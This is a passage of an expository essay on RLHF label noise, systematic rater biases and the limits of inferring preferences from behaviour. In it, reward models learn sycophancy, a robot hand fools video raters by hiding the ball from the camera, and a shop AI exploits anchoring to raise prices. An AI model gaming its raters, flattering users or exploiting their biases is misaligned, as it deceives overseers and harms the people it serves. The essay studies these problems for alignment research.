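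A single label then favours the short answer 40% of the time. A majority of five raters favours it 32% of the time, a majority of 25 raters 15%, and a majority of 101 raters only 2%. A developer who collected more labels to check the result would become more confident in the wrong answer. A reward model fitted to many such pairs also settles on an estimate of the value of 100 extra words that is 0.5 too high, and further labels only narrow the margin of error around that estimate.

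Zhu and colleagues' result on varying flip rates requires the right label to be more likely than the wrong one on every comparison. The length bias breaks this condition when the worse answer is long enough to offset its lower reward, at 200 extra words per unit of reward. On the other pairs, most labels still favor the better answer, but by the wrong margin.

### Evidence that raters err in the same direction

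People who are looking for something rare tend to miss it. Researchers have found this in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects majority votes. Students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous, knowing what share were cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those on average.

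Epping and colleagues then drew one, three, five or seven judgments of each picture at random and took the majority answer. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, larger groups missed more of the cancerous ones. When a quarter were cancerous, the students were still biased towards "non-cancerous", but most of their judgments of cancerous cells were right, and larger groups missed fewer. A majority vote can therefore reduce errors even when raters share a bias. As Condorcet's theorem would suggest, adding raters increased errors only where the average error rate was above one half.

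Pathologists can say which cells are cancerous, but language model answers are harder to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied factual errors in such answers. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and checked a sample of the answers themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
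|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers judged the authoritative answers to be the more accurate ones, when by the researchers' count they were wrong about twice as often.

Carelessness is probably not the main explanation. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, Hosking and colleagues sometimes included an answer to a different question as an attention check, and the crowdworkers gave it the lower rating more than 97% of the time. They also agreed fairly well with one another about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The instructions were to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but the rates of pay imply that the crowdworkers typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers. Many of them may have thought that an answer written in a confident tone did not need checking.

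The researchers checked 300 answers themselves, knowing what they were testing, and they describe their judgments as not strictly unbiased. The answers covered five writing styles, with about 60 per style, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for chance to explain easily.

These figures concern errors that raters failed to notice, but preferences were affected too. In the earlier experiment, a separate group rated 900 answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. In the experiment on tone, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that an assertive tone raises ratings, or that better answers sound more assertive. The hidden instructions give some evidence that tone affects ratings, since the cautious versions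 were rated worst. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which would have lowered the ratings anyway.

Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and co-authors in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. They also cite Sharma and co-authors, who found that training a model to satisfy people's preferences can make it tell users what they want to hear instead of the truth, which is called sycophancy.

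Sycophancy can be a systematic error even when raters' opinions are evenly split. If half of all raters hold one view on a disputed question, half hold the opposite view, and each favours answers that agree with them, their biases may cancel on the question itself. But a reward model that can see the user's opinion in the prompt can learn that agreeing with the user earns a higher score. Both groups of raters favour agreement, so more labels strengthen this pattern.

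### Do learners copy the errors?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a good learner will copy systematic errors in its data. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he says that raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so whatever best predicts their answers must also predict their mistakes. He adds that a system which perfectly maximised such ratings would kill the people who gave them, which is a further claim about how hard the system optimises.

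The necklace example illustrates the argument about prediction. One reward model might score the answers as raters would on reflection, and predict that 75% of labels will favour the short one. Another might include the length bias and predict 40%. If 40% of the labels do favour the short answer, 25 labels are about 900 times as probable under the biased model as under the unbiased one, and 100 labels are hundreds of billions of times as probable. A developer who picks whichever model fits best will pick the biased one, and more data makes that choice clearer.

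Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* raises a puzzle about this in a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia finds Yudkowsky's argument plausible as philosophy, but she knows of experiments by Rolnick and colleagues in which networks learned digits despite 20 noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't likewise cause a small loss of performance instead of a catastrophe. Doomimir says he has evidence, but the dialogue ends before he gives it.

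A commenter pointed out that those experiments never made a wrong digit more common than the right one, and that accuracy had already fallen to about 50% when the two were equally common. Yudkowsky's argument is about cases where the raters' most common label is wrong, and the experiments suggest that a network would learn the wrong label in those cases.

Another commenter used decks of cards to show why the pattern of errors matters. In a simplified version, every card in a deck should read 0, but a third of them read 1. If the wrong cards are scattered at random, the best prediction for each card is 0, so a learner that has seen many such decks will be right about every card in a correct deck. If every third card is wrong, the learner can learn the pattern and will then predict 1 for a third of the cards in a correct deck. The error rate in the training data is the same in both cases, but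 only in the second does a card's position predict whether its label is wrong.

A more optimistic commenter replied that consistently labelling some 1s as 7s is also a regular and easily described mistake, and that the networks had mostly not reproduced it. The first commenter suggested that the networks may have learned the mistake without it appearing in their answers. If 20% of the 1s are labelled 7, a network can learn to give 7 a probability of 20% and still answer 1. Its accuracy would not fall until the two labels were equally common among the 1s. However, another commenter noted that accuracy in one experiment fell well before that point, which this explanation does not predict. A shortage of data may have caused the decline.

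The distinction matters more for reward models than for digit recognition, because a reward model uses the probabilities themselves. Suppose an accurate answer is better than an inaccurate one by 2, but the inaccurate one is 200 words longer. With the length bias, raters choose the accurate answer 73% of the time instead of 88%, so the learned difference is 1 instead of 2. A developer choosing between these two answers would still pick the better one. But the same bias could put a padded answer ahead of a short one that is better by only 0.5. Simplicia's prediction of a small loss is therefore reasonable where the bias is small compared with the real differences between answers, but not where it outweighs them.

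In another dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss how large the errors get. Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be disastrous. Wentworth agrees that errors would be tolerable if they were small everywhere, but thinks ratings are very far from what people want in many situations. One of his milder examples is a day at a theme park, where queues take up 95% of the time but perhaps 30% of what visitors remember. Visitors who rate the day afterwards would tend to make the same mistake, so averaging their ratings would not correct it.

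Tyre also questions whether a learner would come to follow the ratings so closely. It might learn simple lessons early in training, such as that harming people is bad, and keep them after it becomes able to predict the raters in detail. Wentworth replies that training favours what raters reward whenever that differs from what they want. Their disagreement depends partly on what a system learns first. If it learns the task before the raters' errors, a developer could stop training in between. This would be difficult with a bias towards length, since length is one of the easiest features to learn.

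### Experiments with weak teachers

Researchers have to test a learner against something more reliable than its teacher to find out whether it has copied the teacher's mistakes. OpenAI did this in 2023 in experiments on what it called weak-to-strong generalisation. Its researchers trained large language models on labels from smaller, less accurate ones, then compared the large models' answers with known correct answers.

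A commenter on Davis's dialogue made a rough estimate from the published graphs for language tasks. The small model, which was the teacher, was right about 60% of the time. The large model matched about 90% of the small model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The large model was therefore wrong on about 34% of questions, compared with 40% for the small model. This 34% includes the 28% of questions on which it gave the same wrong answer as the small model.

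It may not have copied all 28 points' worth, because, as another commenter objected, some questions are hard for both models, so they would share some mistakes even if both had learned from correct labels. The large models also repeated fewer of the teacher's errors as the size gap between them and the teacher grew. But the same commenter pointed to an appendix showing that large models copied heavily when the teacher's errors were easy to predict. Raters' preferences for length or a confident tone seem likely to be errors of this kind.

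Epping and colleagues provide more recent evidence with human teachers. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, people classified blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. In one condition, people gave yes-or-no answers, and cancerous cells were just as rare in the practice and feedback images. Groups of nine in this condition missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and an image network trained on their labels missed 24% of those in new images. The network may have avoided a little of the groups' bias, but some of its misses probably did not come from the labels, so the difference between the two rates does not measure how much of the bias it copied.

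There is weak evidence of the same effect in language models trained with RLHF. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

### What can remove a shared error

Correcting a shared error takes a different kind of information. In an experiment that Amodei and co-authors reported in 2017, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped a ball. The system learned to hold the hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. More people watching the same video would have made the same mistake, but a view from the side would have revealed it.

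On the labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed in images whose correct labels they knew, and told people whether they had judged these correctly. When half of these feedback images were cancerous, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but also raised more false alarms. When only a fifth were cancerous, groups that gave probabilities also missed far fewer cancerous cells than groups that answered yes or no.

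The largest improvement came from using the known images to correct the probabilities. The correction has the form

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the stated probability, f is the corrected one, and the known images determine α and β. Raising β makes every estimate higher, and α controls how extreme the estimates are. Epping and colleagues first corrected each person's answers separately. With the rarer feedback this backfired, and individuals missed around 60% of the cancerous cells instead of 35% to 40%. Averaging more of these corrected answers didn't help, and the groups went on missing about 55%.

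However, the groups' averages were consistently too low. In one set of labels, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. When Epping and colleagues applied the formula again, to the averages, the groups missed only about 9% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the healthy ones. Larger groups then missed fewer cancerous cells, as they would with random errors. Among the networks trained on labels from the rarer-feedback condition, the one trained on these corrected labels also missed the fewest cancerous cells.

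Hosking and colleagues suggest similar remedies for language models, such as using trained and well-motivated raters or measuring how useful an answer is in practice. For factual errors, experts can supply known answers, as pathologists do for blood cells. It is harder to see who could supply them for the necklace question. To correct the raters' liking for length, a developer would have to know how much of it is a mistake and how much is a real preference for detail.

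## Can behaviour alone show which part is preference and which is error?

Stuart Armstrong uses the example of a shopper who values a cordless keyboard at $25 to show how hard it is to tell a bias from a preference. Asked what they would pay, the shopper names $25 plus a random error with a standard deviation of $5. But suppose someone first asks whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number in dollars. The number has nothing to do with keyboards, yet it pulls their price a quarter of the way towards it:

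price named = ¾ × 25 + ¼ × number + random error

Psychologists call this anchoring. Shoppers whose number is 10 name a price averaging $21.25, and those whose number is 90 name one averaging $41.25. If the numbers average 50, the prices average $31.25.

Random error alone can't explain these prices. If every shopper valued the keyboard at $25 and erred by about $5 in either direction, the average of 100 prices should fall within about a dollar of $25. The actual average, $31.25, is more than twelve standard errors away. Raising the assumed value to $31.25 would explain the average but not the $20 gap between shoppers with 10 and shoppers with 90.

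Two explanations fit the shopper's choices. One is that the keyboard is worth $25 to the shopper, and irrelevant numbers distort their choices. The other is that the shopper chooses well but has odd values, so hearing a high number really makes a keyboard worth more to them. Both explanations predict the same price for every number, so more data can't distinguish them. Neither is simpler, because both use the same formula, one to describe how the shopper chooses and the other to describe what they want.

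The difference matters to anyone acting on the shopper's behalf. Suppose the shopper's number is 90 and an AI assistant finds the keyboard for $35. Buying it loses the shopper $10 if they value it at $25, but gains them $6.25 if they value it at $41.25. Telling the assistant to distrust complicated values more than complicated ways of choosing would favour the $25 explanation, but it would also lead the assistant to treat people's complicated tastes in food and music as mistakes.

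### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem in general terms. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. The person's policy π lists what they would do in every situation. A planner and reward function fit the person if p(R) = π.

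They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the person's surroundings work. This is far more than any real dataset contains, so collecting more data could not weaken their conclusions.

Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. The one-line proof is to choose, for any reward function R and policy π, the planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π. The shopper's prices are therefore consistent with valuing the keyboard at $25, valuing it at $1,000 or hating keyboards, each with a suitable planner. This result is stronger than the earlier one about choice shares and unknown noise, because it holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

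An AI that doesn't know the reward function can do little to limit the damage by hedging, as Armstrong and Mindermann show using a result by Everitt and co-authors. A policy's regret is how far its reward falls short of the best possible reward. For any policy the AI chooses, some reward function gives it a regret at least half as large as the worst regret any policy could have under any reward function.

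For example, suppose the AI must choose one of two outcomes, and the person's reward for each lies somewhere between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret is 2, from choosing an outcome worth −1 when the other is worth 1. If the AI flips a coin, its expected reward in that case is 0, so its expected regret is 1. No other strategy guarantees a lower expected regret. The bound describes the worst case, which may be unlikely.

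### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Learners usually escape such impossibility results by favouring simple explanations, the principle known as Occam's razor. A planner that ignores its reward function looks contrived, so we might expect this principle to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, its Kolmogorov complexity. They find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit:

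- The person wants nothing. Every action has a reward of 0, and the planner produces their behaviour regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Each action they take has a reward of 1, and every other action has a reward of 0.
- The person is perfectly irrational and hates everything they do. Each action they take has a reward of −1, every other action has a reward of 0, and they always pick the worst.

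Running any planner and reward function that fit the person reproduces the person's policy, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each absurd pair consists of that shortest program and a few extra lines, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the absurd ones.

A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it also has to specify which part of the behaviour is preference and which is error. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann note that anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a sensible explanation would have to quantify the bias for each. They also cite evidence that people separate preference from error differently. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In a 1974 study of a puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some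 changed their minds after hearing an argument. If thoughtful people divide the same behaviour in different ways, choosing one division takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer, since nobody has formally defined what makes an explanation sensible.

They have a further argument that doesn't depend on the conjecture. Suppose we had found the right planner p and the right reward function R. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then

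−p(−R) = p(R) = π

so the person's behaviour fits equally well with the opposite of everything they want. In this version, the shopper wants to lose money on keyboards and nearly always fails, and anchoring is one of their rare successes. The program for this explanation needs only two extra minus signs.

The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character and all others are extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open question. Small differences in length can also have large effects, because the usual way of turning length into probability halves an explanation's probability with each extra bit. If the two minus signs took ten bits, the reversed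 explanation would be about a thousand times less likely. But to rely on this, we would need a reason to trust one language's count of the bits over another's.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the explanation that the person wants nothing, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd explanations, but an observer could then divide situations into two groups and use one absurd explanation in each.

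One objection is that the same argument would make physics hopeless, a conclusion nobody draws. Physicists also divide what they observe into the laws of nature and the conditions the universe started from, and simplicity may not single out the intended division there either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post on the subject, contrasts the two cases, noting that if two physical theories make identical predictions, we can use either. The keyboard example shows why preferences are different. An assistant that only had to predict the shopper's prices could use either explanation, but one that spends the shopper's money has to choose between them.

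### Christiano's argument

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He considers a plan in which an AI watches what its user says and does, infers what the user wants, and helps achieve it. The "easy" version of the problem assumes the AI has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour.

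With those resources, the AI could predict people extremely well. Christiano argues that accuracy is the right standard for a system meant to imitate people, but not for one meant to make better decisions than they do. An accurate prediction includes both the good and bad parts of people's decisions, while a helpful system has to keep only the good. He doubts that describing human imperfections separately would be any easier than describing human behaviour as a whole, because people's decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, rather than from a rational process with some noise added.

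Looking for what the brain is "really" optimising doesn't solve the problem either. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people want when they ask an AI for help.

### Assumptions from outside the data

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions not learned from watching behaviour, because their theorems apply to human observers too. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable choice as well as what people do. One is that someone who pays more for a keyboard after hearing an irrelevant number has made a mistake. Each of the following remedies relies on such an assumption.

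The simplest approach is to assume that people are roughly rational and to specify how they fall short. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, infer people's goals even from plans that fail. They assume that people plan a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again. A failed attempt can then reveal what someone was trying to do, whereas an observer who assumed perfect planning might conclude that they wanted to fail. But the observer has to assume how people plan, and the inferred goals depend on that assumption.

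Another approach is to label some examples. A developer could tell a system that anchoring in the keyboard case is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often overlook options they have never seen. The system would have to generalise from these examples to other biases. In what Armstrong calls the optimistic scenario, a few labels are enough, because biases resemble one another more than they resemble preferences. In the pessimistic scenario, biases have little in common, and some are closer to preferences than to other biases. Racial bias, hindsight bias and anchoring, for instance, seem very different. Labels for one would then be little help in identifying the others. This approach assumes that the labels are correct and that the optimistic scenario is closer to the truth.

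Developers could also learn a bias from tasks in which they already know the person's goal, because behaviour does provide evidence about p when R is known. For example, an experimenter could sell tokens redeemable for $25 in cash. If buyers who had heard the number 90 offered $41.25 for one, the excess would clearly be an error. The developer could then subtract the same error from the prices people offer for keyboards.

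This assumes that the buyers want only the money, and that they make the same errors when nobody knows their goal. The second assumption is doubtful, because people who know that a token is worth $25 have little reason to be swayed by another number. Shah and co-authors tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and co-authors found this difficult without prior knowledge.

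For language models, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes modelling what each rater knows. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry model according to how well a rater's judgment should match their true preferences. If a rater couldn't have checked a factual claim, their vote for a false answer is weak evidence that they don't mind falsehoods. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. The method relies on an assumption that doesn't come from the votes, that raters would have cared about the error if they had known of it. Few people would dispute this for factual errors, but it is harder to settle whether a preference for a certain response length is an error.

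### Asking people, or looking inside them

Asking people which of their choices were mistakes doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour. The policy π includes what they would say, and a planner can distort an answer as well as a purchase. Treating the answers as evidence means assuming that people are better at recognising their mistakes than at avoiding them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's accounts of their values changed with the order of the questions, and others in which people failed to see their own biases. A shopper, for example, might sincerely deny that the number affected their price.

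A more modest proposal is to compare what people do with what they approve of. People tend to favour immediate rewards more in their actions than in their stated wishes. If their preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This method requires no list of biases, but it assumes that preferences stay fixed while biases change. It also misses any error that affects actions and approval equally.

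Armstrong and Mindermann also consider evidence from inside the chooser's head. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out that the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. Her call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites here. If we could look inside her head and see that she estimated the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first need to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's confidence, and working that out would require further assumptions.

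Letting an AI learn people's biases is also risky. In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (2022), Armstrong summarises a paper he wrote with Rebecca Gorman about a simplified recommendation system. They conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, because it can exploit them without giving people anything in return. A shop's AI that had learned the keyboard formula could raise the average price a shopper names from $21.25 to $41.25 by mentioning 90 instead of 10. Gorman and Armstrong therefore recommend teaching an AI people's preferences directly, labelled as preferences, instead of having it learn their biases and work out their preferences from those, though someone still has to decide what to label as a preference.

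### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Any model of how people choose will be partly wrong. Whether it is still usable depends on how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred rewards. Researchers have studied this mostly in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's sequence of actions, such as their moves in a game.

Hong and colleagues prove a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic one concerns actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any assumed model, they can construct a person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as we like, but whose inferred rewards are badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person is unusually likely to take exactly the actions in the dataset, and otherwise behaves almost as the model predicts.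 They consider such a person too contrived to be likely in practice.

Their optimistic result requires the choice probabilities to be strongly log-concave in the rewards. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. In that case,

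expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average model error

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. Halving the model error halves the limit on the squared reward error. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

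Bounds on the model error exist for some specific biases, but they can be too loose to help. Suppose a person values a reward 0.98 times as much for each step of delay, and the model assumes 0.99. With four possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the formula for this bias limits the model error to 400. A model that treated all four actions as equally likely could never have an error above 1.4.

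The experiments were more encouraging. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip off course, or cared too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred rewards grew gradually with the error in the model of these people. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner inferred the pad's location from their play, and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards how they really played.

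In each experiment, however, the learner had to find only one number, such as the position of the pad. It started from the assumption that the players wanted to land there, so it could not conclude that they wanted to crash. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a correct model would identify the rewards uniquely, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this is impossible unless the planner is known.

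Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors in the model are harmless. One model they consider is the Boltzmann-rational model, which extends Bradley–Terry to sequences of actions by making actions with better long-run results more likely. Suppose a learner assumes this model, has unlimited data, and observes someone who takes every action at least occasionally. The learner will find a reward function that correctly identifies the best course of action if, in every situation, the person's most likely action is the best one. The shopper whose number is 90 does not meet this condition at prices between $25 and $41.25, where they usually buy even though they would be better off not buying.

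A learner needs a much more accurate model to rank every course of action correctly than to find only the best one. To rank them all, it can be wrong about how noisy the person is, but about nothing else. A learner that assumes people always act optimally has no protection against any error in its model.

Slightly wrong assumptions about the discount factor, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later, can produce very wrong results, though Skalse and Abate expected only slightly wrong ones at that point. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all courses of action identically. For the standard models, any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, which means that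 the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

For example, suppose a reward function gives 990 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is worth 990 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel and the room doesn't affect anyone's choices. If we assume a discount factor of 0.99, behaviour therefore can't show whether this reward and penalty belong in the reward function. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980 on entry, and passing through the room appears to be worth 10. That could outweigh everything the person cares about. Larger rewards and penalties would have the same effect with a smaller error in the discount factor. Mistaken beliefs about how actions affect the world cause the same kind of problem.

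Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in observed behaviour can correspond to almost opposite reward functions. For example, people who very slightly prefer A might choose it 50.5% of the time, while people who prefer B by the same margin choose A 49.5% of the time, so the two groups behave almost identically despite having opposite rankings. The difference in rankings would matter little if neither group cared much about the choice, but a near-even split can also come from people who care a great deal and choose very erratically.

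These results answer a different question from those of Hong and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Skalse and Abate look for the worst case among all possible reward functions, while Hong and colleagues average over datasets and assume conditions that exclude many bad cases. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards, because two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank everything in opposite orders.

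Errors are more likely to stay small when the developer can rule out most reward functions in advance, as in Lunar Lander. The payment and charge for the room cause no trouble if the developer knows that rooms don't matter. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in this way, but warn that the true reward function has to be among those that remain. Errors about discounting also matter less for comparison labels, because a rater choosing between two finished answers isn't planning ahead. The best option must still be the most likely choice, though, and it may not be if raters favour a confident tone or extra length.

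## Do people have stable preferences to recover?

A flip rate only makes sense if a person has a preference before anyone asks about it, because a flip is a departure from that preference. Psychologists have long doubted that people always have one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by supposed differences between the pairs, and nobody mentioned position.

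A reward model fitted to these choices would give the right-hand pair a reward nearly 1.4 higher than the left-hand pair. Shuffling the order reveals what ordinary raters prefer, but here it would cancel the bias toward the right-hand pair and leave no preference to recover, because the stockings were identical.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if the person forms it when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues review the evidence that people construct preferences this way. People may choose one gamble over another but then score the second higher. They also choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when told that 10% die. The political scientist John Zaller's explanation is that people hold many, sometimes conflicting, considerations on a question and answer from the few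 that come to mind at the time.

When people's answers change with how a choice is described, the variation differs from noise because there is no true answer that the others miss. If a patient accepts a treatment under one description and refuses it under another, averaging the two answers gives a 50% acceptance rate, which describes neither answer.

Other answers, called non-attitudes, reflect even less of a stable preference. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that when researchers asked people the same policy questions at different times, many people's answers on many issues were almost uncorrelated.

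Wu tested how firmly people hold their judgments of AI answers. Fifty people recruited online chose the better answer in each pair, then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed the swap in only 9% of the 200 cases. One person praised a rejected answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

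The experiment shows that people will defend a choice they didn't make, but they may still have had a preference when they first chose. The new page showed only one answer, so they could check it only against their memory, and they may have trusted the page more. Some of their explanations fitted the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests they remembered part of it. We also can't infer how many ordinary labels are wrong from the 91% who missed the swap, since ordinary labelling involves no swaps. Asking people the same question again is a more direct test.

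### Asking the same question twice

Suppose a rater has a fixed preference between two answers, and each of their labels flips independently with probability e. Two labels for the same pair differ if exactly one of them is wrong. The first can be wrong and the second right, with probability e(1 − e), or the other way round, with the same probability. So

probability that the two labels differ = 2e(1 − e)

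If a rater answers the same question twice, and each answer independently has probability e of being flipped, the two answers will disagree 18% of the time if e is 0.1, 32% if e is 0.2, and 50% if the rater answers at random. A developer can therefore estimate a rater's flip rate from how often they contradict themselves, without knowing any of the right answers.

However, a rater who has changed their mind also contradicts themselves. To separate the two causes, we can ask some questions twice in one session and again a month later. If the answers differ 18% of the time within a session, e is 0.1. If preferences then change on a share c of the questions, answers from different months differ with probability

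0.18 + 0.64c

because a change of preference turns the 18% chance of differing into an 82% chance. If the answers differ 34% of the time, c is 0.25, so the rater has changed their mind on a quarter of the questions.

The true-and-error model, which Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, sets out, builds on the same idea. It assumes that a person has fixed true preferences within a block of questions but may have different ones in another block. Errors are independent, and each question can have its own error rate. Suppose a person chooses between a safe and a risky gamble twice in each block, and truly prefers the safe one in a share p of the blocks. Then

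probability of choosing safe twice = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

The first term covers blocks where they prefer the safe gamble and make no mistakes, and the second covers blocks where they prefer the risky one and make two. If p is 0.7 and e is 0.1, they choose safe twice in 57% of blocks, risky twice in 25%, and one of each in 18%. An observer could calculate p and e from these three percentages.

The data can also refute the model. The model predicts that people switch from safe to risky as often as from risky to safe. If 15% of blocks went one way and 3% the other, independent error alone would not explain the difference.

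Researchers who repeat a question have to ask others in between, so that people don't just repeat an answer they remember. Estimating one person's flip rate also takes many repeats. Over 20 repeated questions, a rater with e at 0.1 contradicts themselves 3.6 times on average and one with e at 0.2 does so 6.4 times, but the worse rater will look at least as consistent as the better one about one time in five. Someone who always took the right-hand stockings would never contradict themselves. To detect that, the researcher has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the position or the wording.

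### Do preferences go round in circles?

A person whose preferences change may still have a consistent ranking at every moment, but someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time cannot rank the three consistently. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment that many researchers have cited as evidence that people can have such circular preferences.

Tversky used five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In a modern version, they range from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. The odds of neighbouring gambles differ by only 1 in 24, so people might ignore them and take the larger prize. The difference in odds between the two extremes is obvious, so there they might take the better chance. Someone who chose this way would prefer each gamble to the next, but the last to the first.

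Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this standard, some of the volunteers' preferences were circular.

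Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that one person's majority choices can form a circle for the same reason a group's majority votes can. In their example, a professor meets a student three times a week and always picks the closer of two places. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A each two-thirds of the time, although her ranking on any given day is never circular.

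Changing rankings can't produce every pattern of choices, though. Suppose a person chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, the person also prefers A to C. In general,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Someone who chose A over C only 70% of the time would break this limit, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1.

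Six of Tversky's eight participants broke the limit for at least one set of three gambles, but Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Each student chose between every pair in each set 20 times, and played one of their chosen gambles for real. Only one student broke the limits by a statistically significant amount, and did so in both cash sets. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly generated patterns that broke the limits, so it would probably have found circular preferences if they were common and pronounced.

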